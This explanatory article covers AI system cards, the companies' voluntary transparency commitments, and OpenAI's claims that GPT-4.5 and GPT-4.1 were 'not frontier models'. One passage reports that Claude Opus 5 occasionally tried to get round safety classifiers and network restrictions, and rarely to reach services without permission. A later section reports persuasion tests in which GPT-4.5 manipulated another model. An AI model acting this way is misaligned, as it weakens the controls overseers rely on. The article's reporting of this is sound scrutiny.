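# "Not a frontier model": how AI companies have justified releasing models without full safety reports

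## Safety reports and the promises to publish them

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a safety report when they release a major new one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call this report a system card. Google publishes a shorter document, called a model card, with each of its Gemini models. In these reports, the company describes what the model can do, which dangers its staff tested for, what they found and which safeguards they added. Since 2025 some companies have released models without a report, or with one that came weeks late or was only a few pages long. They have justified this by saying that the model was not a "frontier" model (roughly, one among the most advanced in the field), that it was only an experiment, or that it was no more dangerous than a model they had already tested. Judging these defences requires knowing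 what the reports are for and what the companies had promised.

The term "model card" comes from a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a standard way to document a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used that proposal as a baseline to compare recent documents from five leading developers, and found large differences in scope and depth. OpenAI's GPT-5 document gave the most room to safety tests, while Meta's Llama 4 document put more weight on matters such as the model's environmental footprint and how it behaves when others fine-tune it. Documentation varies even more outside the big companies. Of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and that was often superficial.

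### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September 2026, is a current example of the fuller kind of safety report. It begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, which are skills that could help someone do harm on a very large scale. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two levels, which it defines in the *System Card* (2026) for the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 5. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind.

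Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, largely based on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated three weeks earlier, presents it as one of two forms of the company's most capable model. The other, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards for general use. In the weapons tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

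Opus 5.5 equalled or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every hacking test in the card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new methods of attack. The company also assessed whether the model could take over AI research, since a sudden speed-up might leave safety work behind. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that the company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period.

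The card then describes safeguards against misuse, which for models at CB-1 include classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones), payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. For hacking, it chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) while it worked to reduce how often its classifiers mistakenly flag harmless requests.

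The card includes unflattering results that nobody would expect in an advertisement, which is a good part of the reason for having one. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, working on its own in coding and computer-use settings without the commercial product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

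Other tests check whether the model deceives its users, exceeds its instructions or works around human control even when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic tests this mainly with an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had the best audit scores of any so far and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. This part of a card can also include evidence from real use. For Opus 5, Anthropic monitored use of the model inside the company and found occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service without permission. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

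### From test results to a release decision

A company acts on the results of this testing according to its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In the card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI also reported a full suite of safety evaluations before release. The two companies' frameworks differ in detail, but in each the company names a level of capability in advance, tests whether the new model has reached it, and if so releases the model only with safeguards it considers sufficient.

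Anthropic describes its testing procedure in the Opus 5 card. Staff test several snapshots of the model during training, then judge the version they intend to release by its own results and by the trend leading up to it. They use automated tests, attacks by outside experts, third-party assessments, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The results go into a system card, which comes out with the model and covers only that model, and a longer Risk Report, which covers all the company's models and appears on its own schedule. The card mostly refers back to the previous month's report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that Opus 5.5 might pursue aims of its own. In that report, the company argues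 its case in eight numbered claims and lists as one limitation that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability level takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it treats recent models as if they had. It may put less effort into determining whether a model has reached a level if the safeguards for that level are already in place, since the answer would change little. It may also skip the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier.

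The argument that a new model is no more dangerous than one already tested, called the reference model, also appears in published safety reports. Anthropic used it in the Opus 5 card, which runs to more than 190 pages. The company said that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Claude Mythos 5. Because Anthropic also published new results for Opus 5, readers could see that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored about the same on the automated weapons tests, and that the company had relied on further evidence to rank Mythos 5 as the stronger. When a company makes the same argument without a report, readers get the conclusion without the results behind it.

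### Why outsiders depend on the reports

Before a release, hardly anyone outside the company sees the test results. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 itself. It also used some outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, but such testers work on the developer's terms. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement. It had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface, and used five tasks to gauge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said that it did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, and that it did not assess whether the model was well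 behaved. Anthropic reported that outside testing agreed with its own conclusion about AI research. This gives that conclusion some support, but the card's findings on weapons, hacking and most other subjects still depend on the company's word or on other testers.

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to give governments access to test their systems before release. In late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

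Outside researchers can and do test a model once it is on sale, but by then the public already has it. They also normally get only the version with safeguards, so they cannot easily repeat the tests that a developer runs on a helpful-only version. Much of the information in a card is not available from any other source.

No US law required AI developers to issue safety reports until California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues wrote that AI transparency "remains largely voluntary", and they thought incentives discouraged it. Thorough documentation takes dedicated staff and can reveal methods to competitors, and a company in a hurry tends to put the product first. In place of a legal requirement, companies had made public promises to publish the reports.

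### What the companies promised, and when

The first promise dates from 21 July 2023. On that day the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the duty to publish is the sixth of its eight commitments. The companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". They also agreed on what should go into such a report:

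- the safety evaluations they had carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities, so far as it is responsible to disclose them;
- limits in performance that bear on how people should use the model;
- its effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find out whether it is fit for release.

This closely matches the contents of a system card, and it is the most specific promise the companies made. But the commitment contains no deadline, so a company that published weeks after a release could say it had kept its word, even though the preamble describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the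 commitments did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

A second, looser promise followed in October 2023, when the G7 countries adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, count Google among the companies that committed to it. Under the code, developers undertake to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of their advanced systems.

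The third set of commitments came at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK co-hosted. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe signed at the outset, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some press reports date the commitments to February, probably because the government updated the document on 7 February 2025 to add more signatories.

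At Seoul, the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks and information about how they applied them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that leading developers that had not yet published a framework would do so before the next summit, in France. In the wording that Nolan and Kahn quote, the companies agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety work, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were still to give their home governments any details that were too sensitive to publish. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing a model's risks.

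The Seoul promise covers more companies than the 2023 White House text and brings in the frameworks, which the earlier text did not mention. It is weaker in that it does not commit a company to a report on each model. Another clause, quoted in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, has developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it, but a company can do that without publishing anything. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, also points out that no jurisdiction enforced the commitments. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A year later, after several late or thin reports, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy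 and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to write transparency rules "that the companies can't shirk".

These promises do not commit a company to publishing a report on every model. Where the White House text mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The Seoul commitments concern frontier AI, which Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains as systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The 2023 White House text also calls for a report only when a release is new, significant and public. A developer can argue that an updated model is not new, that a small one is not significant, or that a trial version is not yet a public release. Neither text appoints anyone to rule on such claims, so the developer decides whether it owes a report.

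## Four meanings of "frontier model", and the case of GPT-4.5

A developer that decides whether its own model is at the frontier can reach different answers depending on the definition it picks. Governments and researchers have used at least four definitions. Two compare a model with its rivals, one depends on how much computation went into training it, and one depends on how much harm it could help someone do. Companies have also compared new models only with their own earlier ones. These approaches can classify the same model differently. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it described it both as its largest model and as "not a frontier model".

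### Comparing a model with its rivals

The narrowest definition is in the July 2023 White House commitments, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*. Their scope clause requires a model to be "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan among the released models. Ee and O'Brien took the clause as a definition of frontier models, although strictly it describes models beyond the frontier.

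The commitments therefore did not cover a model that only matched the best existing one. CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, pointed out within days that they did not apply to any system no more capable than GPT-4. A developer could release a second GPT-4, with all the same dangers, without having to publish a report.

Two words in the clause are also vague. "Current" might mean July 2023, when the companies signed, or the day a new model comes out. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, which almost any large model released in 2025 would exceed. If it means release day, the threshold rises as better models come out, and a company has to report only when its new model surpasses all of them. "Overall" is vague because the White House gave no method for comparing a model that writes better with one that is better at mathematics.

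The UK government and its co-host set a lower bar at the Seoul summit, where they defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only matches the most advanced ones qualifies, so several companies can have frontier models at once. The British government had already used almost the same definition in its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), which referred to "today's most advanced models" and gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples.

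The Seoul definition is also incomplete, because it does not specify how many capabilities a model must match. This matters because a closing note limits every mention of models or systems in the commitments to frontier ones. If a company decides that a model is not at the frontier, it has no duty under the commitments to assess the model's risks before release or to be open about them. The same limit applies to a passage in which the signatories affirmed existing good practice, including public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

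### Compute, danger and the company's own baseline

Some definitions of "frontier model" are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold can be moving or fixed. *Data on AI Models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a moving threshold and defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Lawmakers have preferred fixed thresholds, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law. A compute figure leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "overall more powerful", and a developer can calculate it before running any safety tests. Outsiders usually cannot, because most leading developers keep the figure secret.

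The remaining definition is based on danger. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government chose the systems to discuss at Bletchley by the risks they might pose. It expected to find the most dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models at the frontier, but also in some specialised systems, which the other definitions exclude or could easily miss. The companies' safety frameworks take a similar approach. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR found capability thresholds in every policy it first studied, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. On this view, a frontier model is one that can reach such a threshold.

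Of the four definitions, this one comes closest to the purpose of a safety report. It is also the hardest to use as an excuse for skipping the tests, since a company learns whether a model has reached a threshold by testing it. If the company keeps the results to itself, nobody else can check whether the model reached the threshold.

The Seoul text combines two of these approaches. Companies must decide which models to examine by comparing them with the most advanced models, and then decide what to do about them using danger thresholds that the companies set with outside input. A model excluded by the comparison could therefore never be checked against the thresholds.

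An official text has also used a company's own best model as the baseline. In September 2023 the White House drew up a new version of its commitments for a second group of companies. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This rule is stricter for a company that trails the field, because each new best model needs a report even if rivals passed that level long ago, but it can be looser for a company near the front, whose new model may outperform everything competitors sell and still fall short of the company's own best. OpenAI and Google had signed the July version, so the September wording did not bind them, but OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5 was very close to it.

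### The sentence that OpenAI deleted

Three weeks before the launch, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) for the Paris summit, saying that it remained committed to what it had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. It then released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. In the launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), it called the model its "strongest GPT model".

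In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) opened the chapter on dangerous capabilities by stating that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". In the same sentence, OpenAI described it as the company's largest language model, more than ten times better than GPT-4 in computational efficiency. OpenAI gave two reasons for the label. GPT-4.5 had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with the company's earlier reasoning models, and it scored below three other OpenAI products, o1, o3-mini and deep research, on most of the company's Preparedness Framework tests. o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and deep research is an agent that searches the web and compiles reports.

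OpenAI removed the sentence within hours of the release, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors* (Kahn, 2025) could find no clear reason for the change. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the sentence had turned out to be inaccurate (*OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*). This leaves some doubt about what was wrong, since the sentence contained both the efficiency figure and the label.

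Accounts also differ on how the first version became public. VentureBeat described it as a leak, while Kahn treated it as the paper that OpenAI released with the model. The researcher Nathan Lambert recalled in *GPT-4.5*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, that the public could read the card before the launch video and blog post appeared, and that the card linked from the blog post already lacked the sentence.

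Little else important seems to have changed between the two versions. VentureBeat mentioned notable differences but gave only this one as an example. OpenAI's current web page for the *GPT-4.5 system card* has the same introduction as the first version. It calls GPT-4.5 the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and reports no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. The risk ratings are also the same: medium for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. GPT-4.5's overall rating was medium, the second-lowest on OpenAI's scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safeguards in place.

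OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5, so it did not use the label to avoid a report. The card gives results on jailbreaks, invented facts, bias and every risk category in OpenAI's framework, along with findings from two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI reused sets of hostile prompts from its work on o3-mini and deep research instead of running a new round of attacks by human testers. It said these prompts were still informative because recent models failed many of them.

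*On GPT-4.5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out that OpenAI had made safety commitments that apply only to frontier models, so it could avoid them by not calling a model "frontier". Mowshowitz accepted OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.5 posed no new dangers, but he was concerned about later models. He wanted OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to automatically count any model that used more compute than its previous ones as frontier. His concern was reasonable, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025 on the ground that it was not a frontier model.

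### What the tests found

OpenAI's claim about the scores is best supported by the comparison with deep research. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-4.5 solved 38% and deep research solved 68%. Deep research also scored 38 percentage points higher on tasks that a model would need to master to acquire resources and copy itself. When asked to find the error in a laboratory procedure, GPT-4.5 scored 18%, compared with 24% for o1 and 28% for deep research.

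The models scored similarly on other tests. GPT-4.5 and deep research both scored 72% on questions about the unwritten know-how behind biological weapons, where a PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research each earned at least a bronze medal in 11% of a set of data-science competitions. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on a set of paid freelance programming jobs.

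GPT-4.5 was the strongest model OpenAI had tested in persuasion, one of the four categories in the company's framework. In one test, a model tries to get GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to use a codeword without noticing the trick. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time and deep research 24%. In another, the model plays a con artist trying to talk GPT-4o out of some of a $100 windfall. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate, mostly by asking for two or three dollars, though deep research took more money in total. OpenAI called these results state of the art in the same system card where it denied that the model had new frontier capabilities. It added that it was rethinking how to measure persuasion, because such games are a poor guide to influence campaigns in which people see a message repeatedly.

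A capability ranking also doesn't measure how well a model's safeguards hold. On a test using the most effective tenth of known jailbreaks for each request, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 out of 1 and o1 scored 0.87. On prompts asking for risky advice, such as help planning an attack, GPT-4.5 gave a safe answer 46% of the time, compared with 68% for o1. OpenAI described these prompts as deliberately difficult. Being less capable than o1 therefore doesn't clearly make GPT-4.5 safer, since its safeguards failed more often on both tests.

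"Below o1" also calls for caution because OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound, and that better prompting, further training or more time on a task could bring out abilities its staff had not seen. METR, which had seven days with an earlier version, placed it between GPT-4o and o1 and found that it could complete tasks of about half an hour with 50% reliability. METR cautioned that testing a finished model provides only limited assurance. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might later turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model, which might then show new capabilities.

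### GPT-4.5 under each definition

If the White House threshold is fixed at its July 2023 level, GPT-4.5 was in scope, because it was clearly better than GPT-4. The case is much weaker if GPT-4.5 is compared with the models available in February 2025. Kahn reported that many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, and that it appeared to trail Anthropic's new Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It led in other areas, such as SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where it got 62.5% right, compared with 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. Few people would have called it the most powerful model overall, but "overall" is hard to judge when a model leads in some areas and trails in others.

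The case for calling GPT-4.5 a frontier model is stronger under the Seoul definition, which only requires a model to match the best models. GPT-4.5 matched or beat them in factual knowledge and persuasion but fell behind in reasoning. Lambert thought it was a frontier model, mainly because it was the largest the public had ever been able to try, but the Seoul definition does not mention size.

Whether a model counts as frontier under the danger definition depends on the threshold chosen. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, which met its medium threshold. It considered this risk limited because the people the model could help were already experts. OpenAI did not rate the model high in any category, so GPT-4.5 had reached a dangerous-capability threshold, but not one that would have stopped its release.

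With a private baseline, the result depends on which of its own models a company picks for comparison. In the system card, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with its reasoning models and found that it performed worse. In the launch post, it presented GPT-4.5 as the best of the GPT series, which excludes the reasoning models. Both statements can be true, so a company with two product lines can choose one comparison when describing risk and the other when marketing the model.

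### More compute, less capability

GPT-4.5's strongest claim to being a frontier model is its training compute. Epoch AI put this at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times its figure for GPT-4. Among models already on the market in February 2025, only xAI's Grok-3 has a higher figure in Epoch's mid-2025 list. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes an OpenAI researcher who went further and called it "(probably) the largest model in the world".

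Epoch rightly labels its estimate "low-precision". Epoch appears to have inferred it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put GPT-4.5's compute between about 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶. The method is also somewhat circular, since a model that disappoints on benchmarks will seem to have used less compute than it did.

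Evidence about the hardware suggests a higher number. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and said it had better evidence for these figures than for the number of operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that, a common rule of thumb, the low ends of both ranges give about 10²⁶ operations and the high ends nearly 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4.5 is therefore above the EU's threshold by either method, but nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether it is above California's.

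A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though it gave no figure for GPT-5. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch's explanation starts from the two stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which the developer shapes what the model does with that knowledge. Until recently, pre-training typically used about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to teach models to reason during post-training, and Epoch roughly estimated that this let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In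 Epoch's example, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thought this would have taken more time and experiments than the company could spare while rivals were catching up.

The more capable model also received the higher danger rating. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry, whereas it had rated GPT-4.5 medium for CBRN. OpenAI revised its framework between the two releases, so the ratings are not quite on the same scale. Still, a rule based on training compute alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-4.5 was rated less dangerous.

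It is also unclear which compute to count. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Developers also use larger models to write training material for smaller ones, and Epoch asked whether the smaller model's total should include the compute spent on the larger one. Lambert suspected that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 this way before releasing it.

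### Four models, sorted

The other models in the table below are harder to place by compute. Epoch thinks that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but it calls this speculative and gives no figure for either. For GPT-4.1, it reasoned that the model performed better than GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI had more hardware by then. Since GPT-5, it has been clear that inferring more compute from better performance is unsafe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch relied on Google's resources and the likely quality of the underlying model, because a reasoning model's scores also reflect the computation it uses while answering. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, came out in 2026, too late for Epoch's list. Whether it counts as a frontier model by capability depends on how it compares with other models of that year.

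| Definition of a frontier model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful overall than any model on the market at its release | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Not established |
| Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Arguable: ahead in knowledge and persuasion, behind in reasoning | Disputed; OpenAI denied it | Yes | Not established |
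| More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Yes, by both of Epoch's methods | Probably; compute undisclosed | Probably; compute undisclosed | Cannot be known; compute undisclosed |
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Cannot be known; estimates fall on both sides | Cannot be known; compute undisclosed | Cannot be known; compute undisclosed | Cannot be known; compute undisclosed |
| Reaches a dangerous-capability threshold | Medium yes, high no | No system card to judge by | No critical capability level, by Google's own later account | Depends on Google's test results |
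| More capable than the company's own earlier models | Than GPT-4o yes, than its reasoning models mostly no | Than GPT-4o yes, than its reasoning models disputed | Yes | Depends on which earlier Gemini model is the baseline |

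## GPT-4.1: the argument for publishing no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, along with two smaller, cheaper versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first GPT-4.1 was available only through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build the company's models into their own products. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, gave pages of scores for coding, long documents and following instructions, but OpenAI published no system card. Two days after the launch, Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* that he had looked for any mention of safety concerns about the model and found none.

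On 15 April an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework the same day. On 16 April it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and published a system card for them.

A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT after requests from users, which brought the model to a much larger public. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025), Plus, Pro and Team subscribers got it at once, and business and education customers were to follow within weeks. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the lack of a system card by arguing that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with a model, and that it did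 not surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub that day, a web page with some of its safety scores.

OpenAI never set out its argument in full, but the two statements together imply something like this:

- OpenAI owes a system card only for a frontier model.
- A model is at the frontier only if it goes beyond the models that came before it.
- GPT-4.1 does not go beyond them, so OpenAI owes no card for it.

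### Does OpenAI owe reports only for frontier models?

The argument has some basis, because the White House and Seoul promises cover only frontier models. OpenAI made more detailed promises in its Preparedness Framework. The release date matters for those promises because the company replaced the framework the day after GPT-4.1 went on sale.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was still in force. It committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", such as a doubling of effective compute, which usually means training compute adjusted for improvements in method. It also barred the release of any model that scored above medium. Taken literally, this meant OpenAI had to score every model it released, frontier or not.

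However, OpenAI did not promise in the old framework to publish the scores. It mentioned system cards once, in a list of safety practices it already had. It guaranteed access to the results only to its board and, with redactions, its staff, though it also planned outside audits. The framework is therefore a good reason to think that OpenAI should have tested GPT-4.1, but it gives little reason to think that the company had to publish the results.

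In version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote separate rules for testing and for publishing. It tests any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. The thresholds, called High and Critical, concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI gave four examples of what it would test:

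- every frontier model it plans to release, such as o1 or o3;
- any agent that substantially extends what AI can do;
- an existing model offered under significantly different conditions, for instance with its weights made public, if the earlier reports no longer fit;
- a minor update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, if its capabilities have risen by an unexpectedly large amount.

GPT-4.1 could fall under the last of these without being a frontier model, but OpenAI has to measure a model before it can know that the rise is unexpectedly large. In a footnote, OpenAI added that models it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one already found to be below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump. That might also cover GPT-4.1, but outsiders could not check because, according to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*,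 OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained the model.

Doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The company's leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without the group, although the board can reverse those decisions. If the group ever ruled on GPT-4.1, OpenAI did not publish the ruling.

The publishing rule has a different trigger. OpenAI promised to release its test results and its reasons for deploying for "major deployments", a term it left undefined. GPT-4.1 could fairly be called one, because OpenAI offered it to all developers, presented it as the replacement for GPT-4.5 in the API and called it a "significant step forward in the practical application of AI". The company could answer that the rule's stated purpose is to inform the public about frontier capabilities, and that there is nothing to report about a model without any. Both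 readings are possible, and OpenAI decides which one applies.

Elsewhere OpenAI tied reports to frontier models more directly. In February 2025 it wrote that it regularly publishes system cards "for new frontier AI systems". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". So the claim that OpenAI had promised reports only for frontier models is reasonably well supported, as long as "frontier" has a definite meaning.

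OpenAI cannot easily rely on version 2 for GPT-4.1. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI described that release as the first under version 2. GPT-4.1 had gone on sale two days earlier, when the previous version and its broader duty to test still applied.

### Does a frontier model have to beat earlier ones?

On the day its spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, OpenAI listed, in a post about its safety commitments, the models for which it had already published findings "with each frontier model release": GPT-4o, o1, Operator (an agent that uses a web browser), o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. In February, OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", in the sentence it then deleted. Either GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, or OpenAI used the term loosely in the post.

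o3-mini was also not a clear advance on o1, which was already on sale. In the scores OpenAI published with GPT-4.1, o3-mini is ahead of o1 in competition mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It is behind on general knowledge, with 86.9% against 91.8%, and on a set of freelance programming jobs, where it earned 18% of the available money and o1 earned 32%. If o3-mini counts as a frontier model, a frontier model does not have to beat its predecessors overall. The February list of system cards also included DALL·E 3 and Sora, which make images and videos and can hardly be ranked against a language model.

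Even if these lists only record what OpenAI published and were never meant to define anything, they show that the company had usually published a card for almost every notable release, whether or not the model was the strongest so far. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Releasing GPT-4.1 without one broke with the company's usual practice rather than its promise, which was narrower.

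Another problem is that the Seoul definition of frontier models includes those that match the most advanced ones. Heidecke's statement that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 would also be true of a model exactly as good as o3. To put GPT-4.1 outside the Seoul commitments, OpenAI needed to show that it was less capable than the best models, which is a stronger claim and depends on the scores.

### How GPT-4.1 scored

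The table gives some of the results OpenAI published at launch, in per cent. OpenAI used the highest reasoning settings for o1 and o3-mini.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| SWE-Lancer (share of freelance programming pay earned) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (editing code) | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
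| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
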